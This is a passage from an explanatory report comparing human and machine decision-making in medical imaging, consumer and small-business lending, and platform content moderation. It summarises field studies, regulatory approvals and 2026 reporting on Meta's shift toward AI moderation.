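The radiologists may have learned that the flags they rejected often turned out to be clots, or they may have stopped checking, which would be automation bias. Which of these happened depends on how many of the flags were correct. If 88 of every 100 flags were real clots, radiologists who rejected 30 in the first year missed at least 18 clots, and they would make no errors in the second year by rejecting only the 12 false flags. If only 70 were real, they could have been right about all 30 rejections in the first year, but in the second they would be accepting at least 18 false flags, and those patients would get blood thinners they did not need.

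The study has no independent reference answer, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. The vendor also improved the software's interface, and hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce their liability for missed clots. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the software was introduced and 10.3% afterwards. This gives no sign of a large rise in false diagnoses, but new errors in one direction could have offset corrections in the other.

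Follow-up scans don't resolve the question, because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days and treatment can dissolve a clot before then. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the machine hadn't, both found none in 54% of the later scans, but this doesn't show that the machine was right. Even where both had originally found a clot, they agreed on one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. To separate learning from automation bias, the hospitals could ask experts who can't see the machine's output to reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year. If the share of correct decisions rose, the radiologists learned.

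Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected positive flags, from almost never to half the time. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. The radiologists who moved the cursor over the machine's evidence most often and those who did so least often both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was checking the evidence and the second was ignoring it, which would mean that opposite habits can produce the same rejection rate.

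Part of this spread is probably luck. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, so they would see about seven positive flags a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting any flag, about 7% of those with seven flags would reject three or more. To learn which radiologists ignore the machine, a hospital needs several years of data on each one, or a set of test cases that everyone reads.

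### Reports that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first machine to diagnose without a doctor. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics, and no clinician interprets the result. The task seems to suit automation, since a different machine made fewer errors than doctors in the experiment by Raghu and colleagues. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but no one checks for a false negative until the next screening.

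ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified for sale in the European Union, reports chest X-rays without a radiologist only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest. Oxipit begins each installation by running the program on the hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, and estimates that the program can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

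AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison of ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, equal to about a quarter of the 37,048 that clinicians considered normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of the cleared X-rays (4.3%), and 15 of those cases were clinically significant, or about one per 650 cleared X-rays (0.15%).

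Some of those disagreements may have been the clinicians' mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. The gap is partly because a program meant to clear only the plainest cases will treat almost anything unusual as abnormal, while a radiologist may leave a harmless old scar out of a report. The difference should be smaller for serious findings. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that another commercial program had no more critical misses than radiologists.

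Breast screening followed in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The CE mark allows Vara's AI to report clearly normal mammograms in European screening programmes with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read all other examinations, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms. Whether a programme may use the AI still depends on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect immediate adoption.

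PRAIM is the main published evidence for this use, although radiologists in that study could read every examination. In the AI-supported group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that Vara had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Reading each examination twice, at an average of 39 seconds per reading, comes to roughly 168 hours for every cancer found. From these examinations, radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. The researchers calculated that leaving these examinations unread would have cut readings by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

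The figure of 20 leaves out any cancer that both the machine and the radiologists missed. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at examinations they knew the machine had cleared, which would make the figure too low. Where neither reader used Vara's viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the machine would have tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 with the viewer. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance, or to who chose to use the viewer, but the higher rate is safer for planning.

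If something goes wrong, Vara's monitoring software can return a site to full reading by radiologists. It tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and the site's detection and recall rates. However, detection rates are a poor measure of missed cancers. If the machine began to clear 60 cancers instead of 20 in a population like PRAIM's, the number found would drop by about 2%, which is within ordinary chance variation. Since nobody reads the cleared mammograms, the missed cancers would appear only as interval cancers over the following two years. A programme therefore needs a link to the cancer registry as well as the vendor's monitoring.

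### Signing a machine's draft

Generative AI allows another arrangement, in which the machine writes the whole diagnosis or report and a doctor edits and signs it. Aidoc's First Read drafts radiology reports this way. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, a radiologist keeps final approval, and the FDA has given the tool a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up development but does not permit sale. The FDA had not authorised any tools of this kind by June 2026, but American radiology practices were already using them in research studies, according to Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

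A doctor's signature on a machine's draft helps most when the doctor can recognise a bad draft. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the machine's analysis first did no better than the machine alone. The 2025 trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of when a signature would help. Its physicians got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases when the advice was sound and in an estimated 62% when it contained planted errors. The results below apply those rates to drafts of different quality.

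| Drafts with the right diagnosis | Signed diagnoses that are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% |
| 95% | 89% |

Physicians like these would improve a mediocre machine's diagnoses but make a very good machine's worse, because they would replace some correct diagnoses with their own mistakes. The break-even point is only rough, since it comes from six written cases and the physicians could choose whether to look at the advice. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask more questions, which should make wrong drafts easier to catch.

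A radiologist who signs draft reports quickly will probably catch invented findings more often than omissions. If a draft describes a nodule that isn't there, the radiologist can look at the spot and delete the sentence. But nothing in the text points to a nodule the draft left out, so the radiologist will find it only by reading the whole image as if there were no draft, which takes away most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

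In November 2026, Aidoc announced a study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialists judged the radiologists' interpretations without knowing which had started from an AI draft. This is a good way to compare the finished reports, but to measure what radiologists add to the drafts, a hospital also has to keep the unedited drafts and have specialists judge them in the same way. If the drafts score as well as the signed reports, the radiologists are adding little accuracy, though there may be other reasons to have them sign.

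### Separate the cases or share them

The experiment with 227 radiologists supported giving most cases either to the machine or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. The German figures also support this for the clearest mammograms. A radiologist who reads thousands of examinations already tagged as normal finds very few cancers, may be paying less attention, and recalls many healthy women. In PRAIM's AI-supported group, removing those examinations would raise the share of remaining examinations with a detected cancer from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000, which might make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer.

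The Swedish trial is the best argument for sharing. Detection rose by 29% when radiologists saw the machine's scores and marks. It rose by only 4–5% in earlier Swedish and Hungarian studies that used the machine mainly as an additional source of referrals to consensus. Hernström and colleagues think the difference may come from giving radiologists the information while they read, but the studies also used different software. Separation can still save work without losing cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites the ScreenTrustCAD result, in which one radiologist plus a machine found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

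Separation also has practical drawbacks. About 15% of the women recalled in the machine's group in Sweden were recalled for symptoms, so a programme that leaves mammograms unread must ask every woman about symptoms and send those who report any to a radiologist. Radiologists who see fewer normal images may lose some skill at recognising them, although the evidence on loss of skill is mixed. The programme would also stop collecting radiologists' opinions on the cases the machine clears, which it needs to check and retrain the machine.

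These arguments mostly concern different cases, so a screening programme doesn't have to choose one arrangement for everyone. The evidence is strongest for leaving the most clearly normal mammograms to the machine and having radiologists read the rest with its help, after making their own judgement before they see its marks. The evidence for letting a machine recall women by itself is poor, because radiologists dismissed so many of Transpara's highest-risk cases.

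A trial is still needed in which some clearly normal mammograms, chosen at random, go unread. It would have to be very large, because if radiologists read half of a million such mammograms as usual, they would find about 65 cancers in that half at PRAIM's rate. The trial would then compare interval cancers in the two halves. Vara has published figures of both 150,000 and 250,000 screenings a month on its software in Germany, so its customers could supply a million clearly normal mammograms in seven months to a year. The German programme would first have to relax its requirement for two readers.

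## Loan approval: automated underwriting and the loan officer's override

American car lenders have approved and refused applicants automatically for years, whereas machines that clear mammograms without a person are new. Many lenders still use loan officers for part of the work. Field studies differ on how much those officers add, partly because the officers studied had different information and reasons to approve loans.

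### From application to decision

About 90% of American car loans begin at a dealership. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how a lender typically handles the application:

1. Data checks. The lender gets a credit report and looks for gaps or contradictions, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address.
2. Score. It combines the applicant's general credit score with a score of its own, and uses the risk and the terms of the deal to choose a pricing tier.
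3. Automatic decision. Software approves applicants with a clean history, stable finances and a favourable deal. It refuses those with, for example, heavy debts or a loan much larger than the car's value.
4. Manual review. A credit analyst gets the applications that fall outside the approval limits, and those with missing or inconsistent data.
5. Conditions. The analyst can refuse, approve, or approve on conditions such as a co-signer, a larger down payment or a cheaper car.
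6. Reply. The lender sends its decision to the dealer electronically. It should also store a reason code, a standard label for why it refused someone or why an analyst overrode the machine, which helps with the notices of refusal that the law requires.

This is selective automation with two grounds for referral, borderline cases and bad data. A referral band cannot catch bad data, because a mistyped income can produce a score well outside the band.

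The analyst judges the application by the lender's guidelines without seeing everything that went into the machine's assessment, which keeps the second judgement fairly independent. An analyst may notice that an old bankruptcy still lowers the score of someone whose finances have recovered, or that a stated income is implausible for the applicant's job.

Lenders with similar customers automate underwriting to very different degrees. Ford Credit and Capital One automate almost all of it, while Nissan's finance arm manually underwrites more than half of its loans and Fifth Third Bank manually underwrites all of its own. These shares changed little between 2018 and 2022.

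### Traffic lights in German banks

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts, ten of them from lenders, about German consumer loans of up to roughly €1 million. The banks' software follows rules set by management and does not use machine learning. The interviews therefore show how staff treat a recommendation, but provide little evidence of how good a machine learning model's recommendations would be. Some staff who used the software every day believed it was AI. That could make them trust it too much, since they might assume it had taken into account factors that the rules leave out.

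The front-desk adviser sees a green light if the bank should generally approve the loan and a red light if it should refuse. A yellow light means the software has no clear recommendation. The adviser then contacts a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and decides largely independently.

Advisers also do work that the traffic light does not cover. They help customers enter their finances correctly, because input errors often cause an application to fail, and they handle special cases. One interviewee described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software classified him as having no income. In another case, a bank employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

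Crootof and colleagues say people play a "resilience role" when they keep a process running after a system fails. Züger and colleagues would extend the term to the yellow light, when the software is working but can't settle the case. An online application has no adviser, so the customer has to do the adviser's part.

The same freedom can hurt customers. One adviser complained of colleagues who turned down a business because the bank had once had a default in that industry, which is very weak evidence about the next borrower. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and Züger and colleagues did not compare repayment with and without overrides.

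### The car-loan experiment

The best comparison of people and machines in lending is still the randomised car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues. In the version published in 2025, they report that the machine's loans had 10.2% higher profit and 6.8% lower default than the underwriters' loans, in relative terms. The profit rate was 2.7 percentage points above the underwriters' 26.4%, and the default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies a fall from about 23.5% to 21.9%. Interest on the machine's loans was also 0.44 points higher on average.

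Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to whether the machine or a person decided. They reflect the whole decision, including whom to accept and what interest rate to charge. But they are averages over the 140,000 loans the lender made, and other lenders were bidding for the same borrowers. If the lender had lost 10% of its loans because of the machine's higher rates, the extra profit on the rest would not quite have made up for the loss.

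The underwriters worked without the machine's advice, so the experiment compares the human-alone design with the decider design. It can't show how well underwriters would have done with the machine's score.

### Why the hard loans favoured the machine

The machine had an advantage on complex loans because the underwriters' results got much worse as complexity rose, while its own stayed fairly steady. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how far off a prediction of default was likely to be. The machine's profit rate was 4.1 points higher than the underwriters' among the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points higher among the quarter with the highest.

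An application can be hard in two ways. The retiring man's was hard because one decisive fact had no place on the form, though anyone who heard it could see the answer. A borrower with a short credit history, large debts and a low income is hard to judge because many numbers matter at once, and people are not especially good at weighing them together. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Liu in which loan officers used fewer pieces of information than a machine and relied more on the most striking ones. The car lender's underwriters also worked from applications that dealers had sent in, so they had less chance than a branch adviser to discover a decisive fact.

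The other explanation is the underwriters' incentives. The lender restricted risky loans above 125% of the car's value, for example more than $25,000 on a $20,000 car, and charged more for them. An underwriter who wanted to win the bidding could offer a risky borrower a competitive price just below that limit. Underwriters' loans just below the limit went to borrowers with lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies, at unusually low interest rates. The machine's advantage in profit was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points on other loans near it. Its advantage in defaults after three years was also 8 points larger just below the limit.

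These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because underwriters partly choose the size of a loan, so the loans just below the limit are not a random sample of applications. Still, the pattern suggests that the lender could have got some of the machine's benefit by changing what it rewarded its underwriters for.

### Suppliers with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment whose results favoured giving lenders discretion. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts late payment and suggests a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, about half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider for raising or lowering the suggested limit and were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

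The slider group made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in this group than in the other. Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts, apparently because the suppliers' knowledge was useful only when the machine had little information about a company.

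Discretion made late payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. This may have been deliberate, since the slider group's orders also grew much faster. A supplier can sensibly accept some late payment to win a sale, but the machine predicted only payment.

Both groups could depart from the suggested limits, and often did, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. A supplier that ships goods to a company every month knows that company much better than a car lender knows an applicant, so the result may not apply to consumer loans.

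### Disagreeing in the right cases

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had evaluators decide loan applications alone and then again after seeing a machine's recommendation. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the machine's reasons. The final decisions were better than either the evaluators' first decisions or the machine's.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* describes the officers as "encouraged" to evaluate the recommendations critically, but the experiment did not test encouragement. Its results also give little support for telling officers to disagree more. In the same article, Lu explains that the machine was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of overrides. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides tended to come when the machine's stated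 reasons seemed to contradict each other or the case. They were mostly approvals of good applicants whom the machine would have refused, and they did not significantly increase risky approvals.

Seeing the machine's reasons helped evaluators who had a lot of information about the applicant and hurt those who had little. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this and related research, reports a similar result from another experiment by Lu and Zhang, in which people lowered the default rate below the machine's only when they had both extensive information and an explanation. As in the dermatology study, people seem to need something to check an explanation against.

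### A lender that brought its officers back

The company that Chen and colleagues studied lends to small businesses in China and has tried three designs. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a machine then made all of them until mid-2023, when the company hired experienced officers to make the final decisions with the machine's advice. It did so because a new 24% cap on interest rates kept the machine from setting rates high enough to cover risky borrowers' defaults, and because stronger competition pushed the company towards customers for whom soft information seemed more important.

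The machine now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, decides, and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 loans from 2024 with an estimate of what the machine's terms would have earned. The officers added 0.21% of the amount lent on average, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Their contribution varied with the circumstances of the loan:

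| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution, as % of amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | +0.46 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| Decision made at the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |

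The company assigned applications to officers at random, so whether an officer shared a borrower's home town was largely luck. Favouritism is therefore a fairly credible explanation for the loss from home-town ties. Family support, by contrast, is a feature of the borrower, and an officer may mention it mainly to justify a loan they already want to make. Chen and colleagues interpret the last row as distrust of the machine in complicated cases, where its advantage is greatest.

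Loans were not randomly assigned to the officer's terms or the machine's, so the estimate assumes that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under either. The officers approved credit lines 27% larger on average than the machine recommended, at interest rates of 14.5% rather than 18.2%. The estimate is therefore biased toward the officers if larger debts cause more defaults, and toward the machine if higher interest does. Average profit per loan was only 9% higher under the officers' terms, so they earned more mainly by lending more. That is an improvement if the company had money to spare, but perhaps not if it could have lent it to someone else.

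In July 2024 the company began evaluating loan officers with equal weight on the number of loans they approved and on recent defaults. Afterwards, notes on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and home-town ties no longer did significant harm, but fatigue and distrust of the machine did more harm than before. The company also separated its lending department from its sales department at about that time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

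### When the pandemic began

The car-loan experiment took place in a stable economy. Khoei looked at what happened when COVID-19 made past repayment a worse predictor of future repayment. No lender had randomised its applications to test this, so the study used credit-score thresholds at two lenders where the share of loans approved by a machine jumped. At Nissan, the share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Volkswagen had similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from whether a machine or a person decided.

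Before the pandemic, the machine and the underwriters did about equally well near these thresholds. This fits the car-loan experiment, where the machine's advantage was smaller at high credit scores. After the pandemic began, the machine's loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely than the underwriters' loans to default within a year, and 14.3 points more likely within three years. The comparison covers only borrowers near the thresholds, so it can't be used to tell whether the machine's large advantage on risky loans would have lasted through the pandemic.

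The direction of the 14.3-point estimate is more believable than its size, which looks too large to take literally because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose route depended on the threshold, about 6 in 100 after the pandemic began, so it magnifies a difference of less than one point between the two sides of the threshold.

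Underwriters made smaller and shorter loans after the shock, while the machine's lending changed little. Government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and Khoei thinks underwriters discounted them and anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries. The machine could not learn about the new conditions until borrowers started missing payments. Its disadvantage later narrowed, presumably as lenders updated their models.

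Khoei also compared whole companies. Three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used people. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. Companies differ in many ways besides automation, but this comparison includes the risky borrowers whom the thresholds miss.

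Lenders with underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to manual review. Their staff were already busy, and new underwriters take a long time to train. If a lender gets 10,000 applications a day and refers 10% of them to analysts who each handle 25, it needs 40 analysts. Referring 30% would take 120, and a lender is unlikely to keep 80 extra analysts idle until the next crisis.

A lender can prepare more cheaply by training other staff to review loans and by giving analysts some ordinary applications, so that they know what normal ones look like. It can also write emergency limits in advance, such as a lower maximum loan for a given car. The underwriters responded to the pandemic partly with limits of this kind, which software can apply overnight without any new repayment data. The scarce analysts can then concentrate on the borrowers the shock affects most.

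### Profit, default and access

These studies differ in what they randomised and in what they counted as success.

| Study | What chance decided | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Whether an underwriter or the machine got the application | Profit and default |
| Costello and colleagues | Which suppliers got the slider | Late payment, credit quality and orders |
| Wang and colleagues | Not person against machine: both judged the same applications | Correct approvals and refusals |
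| Chen and colleagues | Which officer got the application, but not whose terms applied | Actual profit against estimated profit |
| Khoei | Nothing; thresholds stand in for chance | Default |

The measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $2,000 and a default costs it $8,000. A cautious lender approves 50 of 100 applicants, and a bold one approves 80 of the same 100.

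| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 48 | 72 |
| Borrowers who default | 2 | 8 |
| Default rate | 4% | 10% |
| Profit | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The cautious lender has a much lower default rate but earns no more profit, and it turns away 24 more people who would have repaid. Khoei's data contain only loans that lenders made, so some of the underwriters' success in the pandemic may have come from caution that also led them to refuse good applicants.

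In China the officers added little profit, but about 61% of the loans they made were ones the machine had recommended refusing. Those borrowers got credit only because an officer overrode the machine. More credit is not always good for the borrower, though. When someone doesn't pay, the company may contact relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and a loan it recovers this way can still count as profitable.

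Fair access also depends on whether equally risky applicants from different groups are equally likely to get a loan and pay the same price for it. The averages above don't measure this, so a lender has to test it separately.

### When an override adds value

If a lender gains $2,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $8,000 when the borrower defaults, lending is worthwhile only when the chance of default is below 20%. If the model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 30%, it recommends refusal, because the loan would lose $1,000 on average. If a loan officer then learns something that correctly lowers the estimate to 10%, overriding the refusal gains the lender $1,000 on average.

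The officer's information has to be fairly strong to justify this. To lower the estimated risk of default from 30% to 20%, it must be about 1.7 times as common among applicants who would repay as among those who would default. Suppose 90% of applicants who would repay and 80% of those who would default say that their family will help. That statement lowers the estimated risk only to about 28%, so the officer should still refuse. A signed guarantee from a relative with savings might be enough.

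Written explanations may become weaker evidence as more applicants use AI to write them. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes a randomised experiment in which 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications. When 15–30% of applicants had used a language model, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. At 60–75%, the applications sounded too much alike, and the evaluators made less effort, became more cautious and made worse decisions. Interviews and documents that the officer can verify should be less affected.

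An officer also needs a reason to use the information well. An officer who earns a bonus for each approval gains from overriding a refusal, however risky the loan. A penalty for defaults corrects this but can make officers too cautious, because defaults are traced back to them while nobody learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders could reduce this imbalance by approving a small random sample of the borderline applications they would otherwise refuse and counting how many borrowers repay.

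Changed conditions are a good reason for an override at first, but they seldom affect only one applicant. If a dozen officers override approvals in one week because the same factory is closing, the lender should change the rule for everyone who works there. Otherwise the next worker's outcome depends on whether a person happens to read the application. Reason codes make these clusters easy to find if someone reviews the codes every week.

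## Content moderation: automatic removal, human review and appeal

A platform can check a moderation decision only by having a person or a machine review the post again, because no later event shows whether the decision was right, as repayment or default does for a loan. Much of the current argument about Meta's and TikTok's systems is over who should do this second review and what the results show.

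### The path of one post

Suppose a journalist in Poland posts a clip from a terrorist group's recruitment video, with a caption explaining how the group attracts teenagers. A large platform can handle the clip in up to six stages.

1. Matching. Software converts the video into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and compares it with the codes of material that people have already judged to break the rules. Fingerprints made for this purpose still match after small changes such as cropping. They find only copies, and they ignore the caption.
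2. Scoring. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break each rule.
3. Automatic action. Above a threshold, the platform removes the post or does something milder, such as covering it with a warning. It may also suspend the account.
4. Review. Posts in the referral band join a queue, along with many that users have reported.
5. Internal appeal. The journalist can ask the platform to reconsider. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, makes this free.
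6. Outside dispute body. If the platform refuses, the journalist can go to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. One such body covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), it has accepted disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts, and also about posts that a platform left up.

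The system would probably remove the journalist's clip at the first stage, because it contains a copy of a banned video. No one would have read the caption, which is the only thing that distinguishes the post from recruitment material.

### Clear cases and cases that turn on context

If two posts with identical content could deserve different decisions, a model given only the content can't get both right.

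| Material | What settles the case | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known child abuse images | The image | Automatic removal on a match |
| Spam, fake accounts, stolen accounts | Patterns across many logins or accounts | Automatic action, with a quick way back for the real owner |
| Nudity | Usually the image, sometimes its purpose (medicine, art) | Automatic in clear cases, referral in the rest |
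| Graphic violence, including news footage | Who posted it and why | A warning screen first, then review |
| Slurs | Who is speaking, and to whom | Review by someone who knows the community |
| Satire, threats, political insults | Tone, local idiom, recent events | Review by a fluent speaker |

No caption makes a child abuse image acceptable, so a match with a known image is enough to justify automatic removal. The volume is also large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million of them concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared.

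Automated systems often have better evidence of account theft than reviewers do. In Meta's example, someone logs in to an account from a new location, then changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest that the account was stolen.

The cases in the bottom rows of the table are harder to judge. A gay man may describe himself with the same slur that a stranger uses to attack him. Satire often repeats the claim it mocks. Machines can also mistranslate idiom before moderation begins. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that, during Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained in court filings that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!". A reviewer who relied on that translation would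 mistake an insult to a candidate for an endorsement.

### Language models that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule from thousands of posts that people have labeled. When the rule changes, people have to label posts again and retrain the classifier. A large language model can work from the written policy. The platform gives it the policy, the post and perhaps the surrounding conversation, and asks whether the post breaks the rule and which clause applies. If the platform decides to allow a slur when people use it about themselves, it can edit that paragraph of the policy without retraining the model.

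A language model can replace both the classifier and first-line reviewers, because these reviewers also compare posts with a written policy. Many of them work for contractors such as Accenture. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta's new tools are built on language models and will take over some of the contractors' work.

Written policies have gaps, though. Experienced reviewers fill them using custom and common sense, and a model will fill them in its own way across millions of posts. A platform also can't rely on the model's apparent certainty to find the doubtful cases, because a model can keep giving the same wrong answer, as Saketos and colleagues found with medical questions.

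Using one model at several stages also removes a check. Suppose a model wrongly removes 100 posts and all the owners appeal. A human reviewer who overlooks 20% of these mistakes would leave 20 posts down, whereas the same model, if used to review the appeals, would leave 80 down if it repeated 80% of them. A different model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that people who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Both could be true if many users give up or get stuck before their appeal reaches a person.

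### Meta's change in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over enforcement "over the next few years" wherever it consistently did better than existing methods. The company said machines were better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those about reports to the police.

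By June, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to the Financial Times report that Wallace cites. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies Meta's 90% target for reviews to staff, but automating 90% of reviews would not necessarily eliminate 90% of jobs. If the remaining tenth of reviews took four times as long as the old average, they would still need 40% of the original hours.

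Meta announced that, in tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. Meta says they can also follow slang, coded language and niche subcultures, but all its examples involve scams, impersonation, solicitation or stolen accounts, rather than satire, reclaimed slurs or political arguments.

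Meta later claimed a 13% fall in enforcement mistakes overall, much smaller than the 60% reported for one category. If the 60% figure is right, mistakes in other categories must have fallen by much less, or risen. The two figures may come from different tests, so the gap is only a reason to ask for a breakdown by category.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the employees who complained to the Guardian about wrongful removals also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. They said users had few ways to get a decision changed. According to Harrison Dupré, one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Some employees also suggested that opaque systems could hide contentious decisions. Meta denied any political bias.

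Two kinds of outside evidence seem to support the employees, but neither is strong. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count would also rise if more people heard of the group and reported to it, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

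The other evidence is a series of mistakes during election campaigns. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. If so, the mistake came from software that looks for suspicious traffic, and the case is weak evidence of how well language models judge posts.

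No Kings needed a correction in less than two hours, which is faster than the human review Meta offered campaigns in Brazil. After a court there ordered the company to treat the presidential candidates equally, it listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

### What each side would have to publish

This invented example puts numbers on how Meta and its employees could both be right.

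| | Share of reviews | People's error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Other languages | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| All reviews | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall and twice as many in the smaller languages.

To support its claim, Meta would have to publish the error rates behind the 13%, separately for wrongful removals and missed violations, and broken down by language, rule and type of post. It would also have to describe how it chose the test posts and who supplied the reference answers. Meta says it compares each model with its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. If those reviewers set the reference answers and the 13% compares the AI with ordinary contractors, the AI could do better than the contractors and still be worse than the experienced reviewers. Experienced reviewers also disagree, so several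 should judge each post.

Examples of bad removals can't establish the employees' claim, because any system this large will produce thousands. In the best test, fluent speakers of each language would judge random samples of decisions from before and after the change, without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them. The samples should include posts that Meta left up, and the results should include how long Meta took to restore wrongly removed posts. Only Meta has the data, so it would have to run the test itself or give outsiders access.

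European law already requires part of this. Platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation and the number of their moderators by language, in a common format, as Maynard explains in a guide to the reports. The European Commission says the first reports in this format came out in February 2026. But they break down the figures only by the EU's official languages, so they can't show how well a platform moderates Bengali or Amharic. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the advocacy group APC, argues that cuts to Meta's safety staff will do the most harm in countries where the company's past failures let online abuse turn into persecution offline.

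### TikTok's smaller staff

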